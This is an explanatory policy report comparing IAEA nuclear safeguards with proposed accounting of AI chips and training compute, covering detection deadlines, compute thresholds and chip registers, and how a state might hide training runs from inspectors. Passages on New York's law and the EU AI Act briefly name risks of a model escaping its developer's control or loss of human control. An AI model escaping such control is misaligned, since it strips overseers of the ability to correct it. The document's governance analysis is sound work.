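# Fissile material accountancy and compute accounting as foundations for safeguards

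## Safeguards, fissile material and AI compute

Safeguards are the measures an inspectorate uses to check that a state has not put a controlled item to a forbidden use. The nuclear inspectorate is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and its main tool is material accountancy. The state keeps records of its uranium and plutonium, and inspectors compare the records with what they can weigh, sample and count. Some researchers have proposed treating specialised AI chips in a similar way. Compute accounting means keeping and checking a record of AI chips and of the operations run on them. How far safeguards could rely on such a record depends on how closely chips resemble fissile material, the plutonium and uranium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction.

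The question became practical in 2026. In July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing AI development (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). According to the letter, as quoted by Fortune (2026), the world currently "lacks" such tools. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), the head of the AI company Anthropic, opposed a pause but proposed legislation that would include speed limits on AI development. Any international version of these limits would need some way to check that the other side was complying.

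### Why a bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium

An atomic bomb works by fission. A neutron strikes a heavy nucleus, the nucleus splits, and the split releases energy along with two or three more neutrons, which can split further nuclei. If on average more than one of those neutrons causes another fission, the reaction grows. Very few substances allow this. A board of consultants to the US State Department, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, concluded that uranium is the only natural substance that can maintain a chain reaction, and they expected no discovery to change that. (Thorium can also yield a bomb material, but only with a fair amount of uranium to start the process.)

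Natural uranium will not explode because only about 0.7 percent of it is uranium-235, the isotope that fissions readily. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which mostly absorbs neutrons without splitting. A bomb-maker therefore has to raise the share of uranium-235, a process called enrichment. Uranium is classed as highly enriched when it is at least 20 percent uranium-235, and weapons typically use around 90 percent. Enrichment is difficult because the two isotopes are chemically the same and differ in mass by little more than one percent.

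A gas centrifuge exploits that small difference. As *Another Dirac* (2010) describes it, uranium in gaseous form enters a spinning cylinder, the heavier gas moves down along the wall, and the lighter gas moves up the middle. One outlet delivers the slightly enriched "product" and another the depleted "tails". A single machine achieves very little, so plants chain many of them together. Engineers measure the effort in separative work units (SWU):

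$$\text{SWU} = W\,V(x_W) + P\,V(x_P) - F\,V(x_F)$$

Here *F*, *P* and *W* are the masses of feed, product and tails, each *x* is the corresponding share of uranium-235, and *V* is a value function, $V(x) = (2x-1)\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$, which measures how far a mixture is from an even blend. To make one kilogram of 90 percent uranium from natural uranium, with tails at 0.3 percent, a plant needs about 218 kilograms of feed and 193 SWU. About 143 of those SWU go into bringing the uranium to 4 percent, an ordinary level for reactor fuel. Roughly three quarters of the enrichment work needed for bomb material is therefore already complete in a stock of civilian fuel, which is a large part of why inspectors count it.

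Plutonium is the other route. It hardly occurs in nature, but uranium-238 turns into it after absorbing a neutron, so any uranium-fuelled reactor makes some. Because plutonium is a different element, it can be separated from uranium chemically, but the spent fuel is so radioactive that this has to be done remotely, behind heavy shielding. Both routes require large, unusual plants. Barnard and colleagues, who had toured the wartime enrichment works at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, wrote that the works were huge and used a great deal of power, but warned that nothing in physics guaranteed that enrichment plants would always be like that.

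### What the IAEA promises

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most of the world's states have renounced nuclear weapons and agreed to accept IAEA safeguards. The standard agreement follows a template, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (INFCIRC/153, 1972), under which a state accepts safeguards on all nuclear material in all its peaceful activities. The system doesn't cover mines and ore mills, and the full procedures start once the material is pure enough to be made into fuel or enriched.

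Paragraph 28 gives the objective as "the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material", together with deterrence through the risk of early detection. The agency undertakes to detect diversion but has no means of physically stopping it. It does not undertake to detect every missing gram, since a significant quantity is the agency's figure for the approximate amount of material at which the possibility of making a bomb cannot be ruled out. The objective covers diversion to weapons or "for purposes unknown", so the agency's task does not depend on finding a bomb workshop. VCDNP (2022) notes that "diversion" is not a term of art, even though the meaning of non-compliance depends on it.

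The template makes accountancy "a safeguards measure of fundamental importance", with containment and surveillance (mainly seals and cameras) as complements. The state divides its facilities into material balance areas, measures and records what enters and leaves each one, and takes a physical inventory from time to time. The agency then checks the state's findings, partly by taking its own measurements. It concludes by stating, for each area, the material unaccounted for (MUF) and the limits of accuracy of that figure. MUF is the difference between the amount that should be present according to the records and the amount measured. Cameras, satellite images and environmental sampling have improved a great deal since 1972, but the IAEA (2014) still placed accountancy, and its verification in the field, at the core of safeguards.

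Inspectors have to establish whether a state's declaration is correct, meaning that what it declared is true, and complete, meaning that it left nothing out. Comparing accounting records with measurements works well for checking correctness at a known site, but it is poorly suited to finding a site that the records omit.

In return for access, the agency must avoid hampering the state's economic and technological development, ask only for the minimum information it needs, and protect industrial secrets. If its Board of Governors finds that the agency cannot verify that no material has been diverted, the Board can report the state, ultimately to the UN Security Council, and what follows is a political decision.

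### The doubts of 1946

Barnard and colleagues considered and rejected a very similar arrangement twenty-six years before the template. Their study is generally known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report, after Dean Acheson, who chaired the committee that commissioned it, and David Lilienthal, who chaired the board that wrote it. The board began by trying to make inspection work, but concluded unanimously that inspection could not provide security by itself so long as nations ran their own uranium and plutonium plants.

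The board's reasoning was partly technical. Peaceful and military work follow the same path for most of the way, so an inspector watching a plant sees much the same thing whatever its owner intends. Inspectors who do no research of their own also fall behind, and cannot search for a kind of factory they have never heard of. But the board gave more weight to the human problems. It cited an estimate that a single gaseous-diffusion enrichment plant would need 300 inspectors, who would have to question staff of every rank and check where scientists were working. The board doubted that anyone good enough for the job would want it, and thought that constant official suspicion would worsen the rivalry that made states cheat.

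It proposed taking the dangerous activities out of national hands by having an international authority own the uranium mines and run the plants. This would make inspection much easier, because any mine or reactor under another owner would itself be a violation, and inspectors would no longer have to judge its purpose. The Soviet Union blocked a version of the plan at the United Nations, and countries instead kept their own plants under international inspection.

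That system has done better than the board feared, but not well enough to prove the board wrong. North Korea built weapons despite it, and it is hard to say how much of the restraint elsewhere is due to inspectors rather than alliances or cost. The board's concern applies fairly directly to AI, because nearly every proposal for compute accounting leaves the chips with the companies and states that own them, which is the situation in which the board thought inspection would fail.

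### Chips, training and inference

AI developers do their computing on AI chips, processors designed for the arithmetic of neural networks and installed by the thousand in data centres. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) makes the fullest argument for governing AI through this hardware. It divides a model's life into two phases, development and deployment. During development, the developer trains the model by passing an enormous amount of data through the network and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until it performs well. During deployment, the finished model performs inference, which means it takes an input, such as a question, and produces an output. One training run takes vastly more computation than one answer, but models produce so many answers that Sastry and colleagues estimate most AI compute already went to inference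 in 2024. The same chips can usually do both training and inference.

The unit of account is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is roughly one addition or multiplication. A chip's speed is measured in operations per second, and a training run's size in total operations. Nvidia's H100, the common yardstick, has a peak speed of about 990 trillion operations per second at a precision suited to training. Real training runs fall well short of the peak, and Sastry and colleagues assume 30 percent for one of their estimates. At 30 percent of peak speed, a single H100 would take more than 10,000 years to perform 10^26 operations.

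Suppose that a state declares one million H100-equivalents (H100e), each with the processing capacity of one H100, under an agreement that every training run above 10^26 operations must be declared. Working together at the same 30 percent, its chips could complete such a run in about four days. An inspectorate would have to check two records, one of chips and one of operations. The chips are physical objects in a building, but a finished computation leaves nothing to weigh, only whatever logs, outputs and model weights the operator has kept.

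### The case for counting compute

Barnard and colleagues were encouraged that a bomb needs uranium. They wrote that protection would be vastly more difficult if atomic energy could come from clay or iron. The argument for counting compute is similar. AI systems also need data, algorithms and skilled people, but Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is the ingredient that frontier developers cannot do without and that governments can control.

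They cite spending as evidence for the first half of that claim. The compute used to train notable AI systems grew by a factor of 350 million over 13 years, doubling about every six months. Chip prices did not fall nearly that fast, so most of the growth must have come from developers spending more. They spent more because larger training runs produced better models. Under what researchers call scaling laws, a model's error on its training task falls smoothly as compute, data and model size increase. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) puts the correlation between compute and scores on standard benchmarks at over 95 percent. Larger training runs also tend to use more data and newer methods, so compute alone does not explain that correlation, but few rough indicators of a model's capabilities are better.

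The second half of the claim, that governments can control compute, rests on four properties, one of which is that large clusters are detectable. Eight H100s in their housing draw 10.2 kilowatts, so a cluster of 20,000 H100s needs more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and its building can cover several football fields. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres exceeded 100 megawatts in 2023. They concede that an owner might put one underground or inside another industrial site, and that satellite images do not show what a data centre is running.

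Chips are also excludable: whoever holds them can keep others from using them, by cutting the power if necessary. Nobody can do that with a published algorithm, as the US government discovered when it tried to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s. Chips are quantifiable, since an inspector can count them and look up or test their speed and memory. Few firms make them. In early 2024 one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactured the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML could supply. Nvidia held over 90 percent of the market for the design of data-centre GPUs, the main type of AI chip. By comparison, each of the dual-use goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

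Sastry and colleagues rate compute "high" on all four properties. They rate the trained model, which is what a government ultimately worries about, only "low" for detectability and quantifiability. The nuclear case is nearly the reverse, because the dangerous product is a metal that inspectors can weigh and identify by the radiation it emits.

Researchers compare AI chips to different parts of the nuclear fuel cycle. Hendrycks and colleagues aim "to treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". They would require a licence for each sale of high-end chips, notification of resales and relocations, on-site checks, tamper-evident cameras and verified disposal of old chips. Their main worry is terrorists and other rogue actors, so the scheme is closer to export control than to one state checking another's declaration, though the records would look much the same. In an appendix on the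 uranium analogy, Sastry and colleagues observe that a chip does the processing and is not the material being processed, so it is more like a centrifuge, and a data centre is more like an enrichment plant.

Chips seem more comparable to centrifuges than to fissile material, which makes accounting for them harder. An inspector who knows how many centrifuges a state has can work out the most it could have produced in a year, but not what it did produce. Chip counts have the same limitation, so inspectors also need the record of operations. Chips also emit no radiation that could reveal them at a border crossing. However, manufacturers can build security mechanisms into the hardware, which *Keep the Future Human* (2023) gives as the main reason to think AI chips are more manageable than uranium. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest, for instance, that a chip could report its rough location, or stop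 working unless an authority periodically renewed its licence.

### The case against

*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, a guest commentary published by AI Frontiers in June 2025, sets out the opposing view. It accepts that AI carries risks and that some international governance makes sense, but objects to the nuclear model on three grounds.

Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and the most consequential use of fission is the bomb, so a regime that hampers nuclear technology hampers relatively little else. AI, by contrast, is general-purpose, with uses in almost every sector, most of them commercial. If that is right, an inspectorate for compute would spend nearly all its time on legitimate activity, and possession of chips would be weak evidence of anyone's intentions. Sastry and colleagues would answer that they want to govern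 only the largest concentrations of data-centre chips. By their estimate, data-centre chips made up less than one percent of all high-end chips produced in 2022.

The sharpest disagreement is over whether AI has an excludable input comparable to plutonium or enriched uranium. The commentary argues that it does not, while Sastry and colleagues conclude from the same facts about TSMC, ASML and Nvidia that it does. They differ largely over how long compute will stay excludable and how much of it leaks past controls. Smugglers have reportedly moved advanced Nvidia chips into China on a large scale despite export controls, Chinese firms have strong incentives to build their own supply chain, and better algorithms can substitute for some of the hardware. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge all of these trends. They expect compute to become somewhat less governable each year, but think that the most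 capable models will stay with a small number of actors as long as more compute keeps producing better models.

The commentary criticizes a regime of denial, describing the non-proliferation system as essentially an export cartel, and a cartel fails once outsiders can make the product themselves. Accounting is less demanding, because a state can count chips without intending to withhold them from anyone, just as the IAEA counts uranium in countries that are fully entitled to it. But accounting still requires every significant producer to be inside the system, so a second supply chain outside it would be a problem for accounting too.

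The remaining objection is that AI's strategic value varies by degree. It depends on how good a state's systems are and how widely it uses them, as with engines or electricity, whereas having even a crude, old nuclear weapon changes how every other state must deal with its owner. This matters for accounting because the IAEA can organise its work around a significant quantity only when a first bomb requires a certain amount of material and matters so much. No known amount of compute marks a comparable step, so a threshold of 10^26 operations has to be a matter of judgement. The commentary allows that superintelligence could be an exception if it came about and gave its creator a lasting lead, but it regards the concept as ambiguous and unproven, and favours work on standards bodies modelled on the International Civil Aviation Organization.

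## Setting the amount that must not go missing, and the time allowed to notice

The standard safeguards agreement commits the IAEA to "timely detection" of the diversion of "significant quantities" but defines neither term. A panel of technical experts, the Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation, was given the task of defining them. According to Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the group worked on this for several years and in 1977 recommended figures for the quantity, the detection time, the probability of detection and the rate of false alarms. The group proposed these as provisional guidelines for planning inspections rather than requirements, and the agency accepted them as such. An agreement on AI would need similar figures, above all an amount of compute and a deadline for detection. Existing laws and draft treaties specify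 many compute amounts but hardly any detection deadlines.

### How much material a bomb takes

The IAEA currently uses these quantities:

| Material | Significant quantity |
|---|---|
| Plutonium (with less than 80 percent plutonium-238) | 8 kg |
| Uranium-233 (made from thorium) | 8 kg |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 |
| Uranium with less than 20 percent uranium-235 | 75 kg of uranium-235, or 10 tonnes of natural or 20 tonnes of depleted uranium |
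| Thorium | 20 tonnes |

The first three are "direct-use" materials, meaning a state could make bomb components from them without enriching them further or irradiating them in a reactor. The other two are "indirect-use".

A significant quantity differs from a critical mass, the amount that sustains a chain reaction in a given arrangement, because it also allows for material lost in converting and machining the metal. The Nagasaki bomb held about 6 kilograms of plutonium, so the significant quantity of 8 kilograms leaves some room for waste. The figure of 25 kilograms for highly enriched uranium is based on an implosion bomb, which squeezes its core and so needs less uranium than the cruder gun-type design. The gun-type bomb dropped on Hiroshima took about 64 kilograms.

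For indirect-use uranium, some material is also lost in enrichment, because the plant always leaves some uranium-235 in its tails. Cochran calculates that a plant needs about 5 tonnes of natural uranium to make one significant quantity of weapon-grade uranium if its tails contain 0.25 percent uranium-235, and about 11 tonnes if they contain 0.5 percent. The agency's figure of 10 tonnes is near the wasteful end of that range.

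### How long the conversion takes

The agency bases the deadlines on conversion time, the time a state needs to turn diverted material into the metal components of a bomb. The estimates assume that the state already has every facility it needs, has rehearsed with dummy components, and has built and tested the rest of the weapon. They leave out the time needed for transport and final assembly. The right-hand column gives the agency's detection goals, as Cochran quotes them from the 2001 edition of its glossary.

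| Starting material | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Their pure compounds, fresh mixed fuel, scrap | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium, thorium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

Cochran checked the shortest of these times, 7–10 days, against the production of the Hiroshima bomb. The Oak Ridge plants had only just produced enough uranium for it in mid-July 1945, and the last finished components left Albuquerque by air on 26 July. If the metal took two days to reach Los Alamos, the laboratory must have made the last components in nine days or less, so the estimate is reasonable.

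The one-month goal for metal is therefore odd, because a state that diverted plutonium metal just after an inspection could have weapon components about three weeks before the agency was due to notice. Cochran thinks a shorter goal wouldn't help much, because ten days is too little time even for the agency's staff to report to its Board and the Board to report to the Security Council, let alone for diplomacy to work. Cochran concludes that states without nuclear weapons should not hold a significant quantity of such material at all. More generally, even perfect accountancy gives no useful warning if the last step to a weapon is short enough.

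The agency plans for two patterns of cheating. In an abrupt diversion, a state takes a significant quantity at once, which inspectors look for with checks during the year. In a protracted diversion, it takes small amounts that add up to a significant quantity over an accounting period, usually a year, and inspectors look for this by closing the whole balance. *A Return to Transparent Safeguards Reporting* (2017), from the Washington think tank FDD, reports how often the agency completed the checks it had set itself. In 2000 it fully met the quantity goal at 88 percent of the 276 facilities with direct-use material and the timeliness goal at 85 percent. It met the quantity goal at only six of nine enrichment plants. A missed goal means that checking was incomplete, not that material was diverted. By 2015 the agency's annual report no longer gave such figures.

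The goals have also become more flexible. The agency can allow itself more time to detect a loss in a state where it has found no sign of undeclared material, and it now writes a separate inspection plan for each state. These plans still include targets such as a required probability of detecting the loss of one significant quantity within a set period.

### The compute thresholds in force

The European Union has the lowest threshold now in force. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", and its developer must assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control among the risks. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026, although the Act does not take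 full effect until 2028.

The US Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law, but states have passed their own. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, both set a threshold of 10^26 operations. Illinois has a law that takes effect in 2027. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that all three states would accept a substantially equivalent federal standard in place of some of their own rules.

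New York's AI safety law is unusually specific about the harm it covers. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), the law defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model might do this by giving expert help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's control. The heavier duties apply only to developers with annual revenues above $500 million. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, but that deadline concerns harm from a model that already exists. The law sets no time limit for the state to discover an undeclared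 training run.

An earlier federal rule, Executive Order 14110, went further by covering computing hardware as well as training runs. President Biden signed it in 2023, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. It required reports on training runs above 10^26 operations and on computing clusters with a capacity above 10^20 operations per second, whatever their owner used them for. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that both the order and the EU Act relied on figures supplied by the companies, with no independent technical means of checking them. A safeguards system would have to add inspections to these reporting rules.

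### The thresholds proposed for treaties

Treaty drafters disagree much more than legislators do. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for agreements or ways of verifying them and found thresholds in four.

The strictest proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring from 10^22. It would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, together outside a monitored site. Some models that already existed were over the training limit. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1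 used roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B roughly 5 × 10^24. They set the limit low because nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous, and they think setting it too high would be a far worse mistake than setting it too low.

In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025) propose banning runs above 10^25 FLOP. They accept that compute measures risk only indirectly, but see no better basis for a rule. Advanced AI has no long record of accidents from which regulators could calculate risk, as they can in aviation, and tests of a finished model cannot cover every danger it might pose.

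The other two proposals, *Keep the Future Human* and Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path*, ban training runs from 10^27 operations and require a licence from 10^25. Both also limit processing speed. *A Narrow Path* sets its ban at 10^19 operations per second, the peak speed of about 10,000 H100s, and *Keep the Future Human* sets its ban at 10^20, the peak speed of about 100,000. Each requires a licence from a hundredth of its speed ban. Across all the proposals, the highest ban on total operations is 1,000 times the lowest. By comparison, Cochran's dispute with the IAEA over whether its significant quantities are too high concerns a factor of about eight, and the nuclear field considers that dispute serious.

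### A proxy for capability

The disagreement is so wide because compute thresholds have no physical basis, whereas eight kilograms of plutonium was enough for a bomb in 1945 and still is. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes the link between compute and risk as a chain of three correlations. Scaling laws tie compute to error on the training task, lower error tends to go with greater capability, and greater capability tends to go with greater risk. Each correlation can fail. For example, some abilities seem to emerge suddenly while error falls smoothly, and the harm a capable model does depends heavily on who wants to misuse it and how well society can defend itself. The paper therefore calls compute "a very crude proxy for risk".

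They still defend thresholds as an initial filter. A developer can estimate a run's compute before it starts, but cannot test a model's capabilities before training it. A cloud provider can also check the compute figure without seeing the model or its data. A developer who cuts compute to stay below the threshold will get a weaker model if its methods stay the same, whereas it could probably lower a benchmark score deliberately with little effort. And because compute is expensive, a high threshold spares universities and small firms.

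Heim and Koessler argue that a rough, easily calculated metric should trigger only light duties, such as notifying a regulator and testing the model. The test results should then determine which safety measures the developer must take. They compare this to the EU's law on online platforms, under which a platform with 45 million monthly users must assess its risks, though the number of users alone does not show that it is harmful.

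Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, doubts that compute thresholds catch the right models. No policy adopted by then came with a justification for choosing 10^25 or 10^26 operations over another number. Researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale, so nobody can tell whether a threshold is in the right place. Small models also keep outperforming larger ones. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters (another word for weights), easily outperformed Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B easily outperformed BLOOM, which is more than twenty times its size. Hooker attributes much of this progress to better data, better training methods and extra computation when the model is in use, none of which a count of training operations captures well.

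These comparisons are less damaging than they look. The small models were newer than the ones they beat, so the examples mainly show that the same amount of compute produces a more capable model each year, which Heim and Koessler accept. They do not show that a developer with a hundred times more compute has no advantage over others using the same year's methods. Parameter counts also exaggerate the gap in compute, since Meta trained Llama-3 8B on several times as much text as Falcon 180B received. But Hooker is right that the numbers are arbitrary, and an inspectorate would have to accept that. A state accused of hiding a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations could plausibly reply that the run was harmless, and this might be true, whereas no state could plausibly say the same of 8 kilograms of hidden plutonium.

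Hooker instead proposes a threshold that adjusts to a percentile of the models released each year, combined with an index of several risk measures. That might suit a national regulator, but it would be awkward in a treaty, because a state planning a run could not be sure whether it had to declare the run until it knew what everyone else had released.

How much the objection matters depends on what happens to runs above the threshold. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) advises against using compute thresholds to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead, because compute is even further removed from risk than capability is. A duty to declare large runs is consistent with that advice, but a ban on runs above 10^24 is not. Scher and colleagues would have to defend the ban as a precaution, arguing that no better test exists yet.

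### A million chips and 10^26 operations

How long the state with a million declared H100-equivalents would need for a training run depends on the run's size *C*, the number of chips *N*, each chip's peak speed *p* and the share *u* of that peak which the chips sustain:

$$T = \frac{C}{N \times p \times u}$$

Suppose that the state's engineers sustain 40 percent of the H100's peak of 989 trillion operations per second, somewhat better than the 30 percent assumed earlier. A run of 10^26 operations then takes about 2.9 million chip-days, which the state can divide up as it likes:

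| Size of run | On 10,000 H100s | On 32,500 H100s | On all 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 42 minutes | 13 minutes | 25 seconds |
| 10^24 | 2.9 days | 22 hours | 42 minutes |
| 10^25 | 29 days | 9 days | 7 hours |
| 10^26 | 293 days | 90 days | 2.9 days |
| 10^27 | 8 years | 2.5 years | 29 days |

The form of nuclear material largely sets its conversion time, so inspectors can plan around it. A state cheating with compute chooses the time itself by deciding how many chips to use. If it put all its chips on one secret run, the run would finish in under three days, less time than anyone needs to machine a plutonium core. Inspectors could not catch that in time with any schedule of visits, though outsiders might notice that the country's AI services had stopped working. If the state used 10,000 chips, inspectors would have almost ten months, but they would be looking for one percent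 of the declared stock.

A compute inspectorate therefore can't have a single significant quantity, because the number of missing chips that matters depends on how often it checks. If it checks once a month, it has to notice about 97,500 chips working on something undeclared, since a smaller group could not finish the training run before the next visit. With quarterly checks the number falls to 32,500, and with yearly checks to about 8,000. Even these figures are too high if a group of chips that escapes notice once can do so again. The state could then spread the run over several visits by saving the half-trained model and resuming later, although a run that lasts three years would produce a model built with three-year-old methods.

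A limit on cluster speed would give inspectors more time. A cluster just below the revoked US order's threshold of 10^20 operations per second would need about 29 days for a run of 10^26 operations, and one limited to 10^19 operations per second would need 289 days. Scher and colleagues' 16-chip limit has the same effect. Sixteen H100s could reach their monitoring threshold of 10^22 operations in 18 days, but would take five years to reach the ban at 10^24. These estimates assume that nobody can join several small clusters into a large one.

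The agreement would also have to define an operation. An H100 runs about twice as fast at 8-bit precision as at the 16-bit precision behind the 989 trillion figure, so a developer able to train in 8-bit could do the 90-day run in 45 days. The agreement would also have to settle which stages of training count. The EU Act's recitals include fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, while Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the main run on a large body of data. They noted in 2024 that fine-tuning usually added about 1 percent, and they thought the exact method of measurement was not critical when training compute was growing fourfold every year. That is reasonable for a filter, but less so for an inspector who has to decide whether a particular run broke an agreement.

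Chips also differ from plutonium in a way that affects the deadline, because a secret training run doesn't use them up. Plutonium put into a bomb stays missing from its store, so a late count can still reveal the loss, but a count after a training run could find every chip in place. The IAEA has a separate term, misuse, for undeclared production at a declared facility, such as secretly putting uranium targets into a safeguarded reactor to make plutonium. Most cheating with declared chips would be of this kind. The state could complete its 90-day run on 32,500 declared chips between two quarterly counts without moving any of them, and both counts would be correct.

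## Listing existing stocks and following new supply

Inspectors can detect a loss by counting only if they know what was there before. A safeguards account therefore has to start with a list of everything the state already holds, then record each later arrival and departure. The IAEA has kept accounts like this for half a century. No one keeps a complete account of AI chips, though manufacturers, governments and researchers each hold parts of one.

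### How a nuclear account opens

Under the standard safeguards agreement, a state sends the IAEA an initial report on all its nuclear material within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect. The agency uses the report to set up a single inventory of the state's material, whatever its origin, and sends inspectors to check it. The state then reports every change in each material balance area within 30 days of the end of the month in which it happens. Besides deliveries, a reactor operator has to record the plutonium that forms in its fuel and the uranium that the reactor uses up, and a fuel plant has to record its waste and any accidental losses.

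A state must tell the agency before it exports more than one "effective kilogram", normally at least two weeks before it packs the material. An effective kilogram is one kilogram of plutonium or a larger amount of uranium, depending on enrichment (25 kilograms at 20 percent, for example). The importing state also reports the shipment. The agency can then match the two governments' reports, and a shipment that left one country without reaching the other shows up as an unmatched entry.

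None of this helps much if a state's initial report is wrong. Later reports record only changes, so the state may never have to explain material it left out.

### Reconstructing South Africa's production

South Africa's opening list was unusually hard for the IAEA to check. The country had run an enrichment plant outside safeguards for more than a decade before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. It submitted its initial report at the end of October, and the IAEA's member states asked the agency to verify that the report was complete. Inspectors therefore had to work out how much highly enriched uranium the plant had made before it closed in 1990.

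They went through the plant's old operating and accounting records and drew up an isotope balance. All the uranium-235 that entered the plant must have left it in the product or the tails, apart from what remained in the equipment:

$$F\,x_F = P\,x_P + W\,x_W$$

The difficulty lies in the tails, a very large mass of uranium containing very little uranium-235. If a plant enriches uranium to 90 percent and its tails contain 0.29 percent uranium-235 instead of a recorded 0.30 percent, the same feed yields about 2.4 percent more product. For a plant that had made a tonne of weapon-grade uranium, the difference would be about 24 kilograms, nearly a significant quantity.

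The agency's early calculations showed apparent discrepancies. In March 1993, President F. W. de Klerk disclosed that South Africa had built six bombs and dismantled them before joining the treaty. The agency added weapons specialists to its team, which examined the records of the dismantling, visited the former weapons buildings and watched the government make its test shafts in the Kalahari unusable. Later that year the agency reported that it had found no indication that the initial inventory was incomplete.

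That is weaker than proof, and it depended on a government that had given up its weapons and wanted people to believe it. South Africa let inspectors go more or less where they asked and had kept its plant records, neither of which a government with something to hide would have done.

Chip inspectors would have a clear advantage over the nuclear inspectors in South Africa, because most states buy their AI chips from foreign companies that keep their own sales records. The records of South Africa's past production were in South Africa. Chip inspectors would depend as much on a state's own files only if that state made its own chips.

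### What outsiders know about the world's chips

Researchers have reconstructed much of the opening list from public information. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 78 percent, to the company that owned them. Epoch attributed another 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners, so hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner.

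Addresses are much harder to find. Epoch identified the facilities that house roughly three million chips, about 15 percent of the total, and confirmed them with permits, company documents and satellite images. It looked only for large sites, so a more thorough search would find more.

A more recent figure suggests a stock of similar size. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts 660,000 H100-equivalents at roughly 3 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, which implies a total of about 22 million. Chips differ so much in speed that the number of chips alone is a poor measure of computing power. Epoch treats 60 of Nvidia's older A100 chips as 19 H100-equivalents, while one of the newer B200s equals more than two. An opening list would therefore have to give the model of every chip.

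Outsiders can produce figures like these without anyone's cooperation. Under an agreement, states would declare their chips and the addresses where they are held, and inspectors would use the outside figures to look for omissions. Suppose the state that declared one million H100-equivalents has another 32,500 that it didn't declare, enough for a run of 10^26 operations in 90 days. Sales records would have to be accurate to about 3 percent to expose the excess. To expose 8,000 hidden chips, which could finish the run in a year, they would have to be accurate to better than 1 percent. Public data are not nearly accurate enough, because 22 percent of the world's chips haven't been traced to a particular company. Nvidia's own books might be accurate enough, at least for the first buyer of each chip.

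### Where a chip could enter the register

New chips are easier to follow than old ones, because nearly all of them start in a few factories.

| Stage | Who does it | What a register could record |
|---|---|---|
| Making the processor | TSMC, for almost all advanced chips | Silicon wafers processed, working processors per wafer |
| Making high-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Memory stacks sent to each packaging plant |
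| Packaging and final test | Mostly TSMC | Model, serial number and cryptographic key of each working chip |
| Server assembly | Supermicro, Dell, Asus and others | The chips in each server, and its buyer |
| Distribution and resale | Many firms | Each change of owner |
| Installation | The data centre's operator | Site, owner and users |

The best time to enter a chip in the accounts seems to be at the final test after packaging, the step that joins the processor to its memory on a common base. Before the test, nobody knows exactly how many chips will work, and afterwards they go to different server makers. Memory shipments provide a separate check on the total, because an H100 uses five stacks of memory and the number of stacks shipped limits how many chips a packaging plant can have produced. Inspectors could compare the memory makers' records with the packaging plant's, much as the IAEA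 compares an exporter's report with an importer's.

Chips become harder to track after server assembly. Jacob Feldgoise, who studies export controls, told Tavenner (*Should We Track AI Chips?*, 2026) that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user. Each sale is another opportunity for someone to divert the chip.

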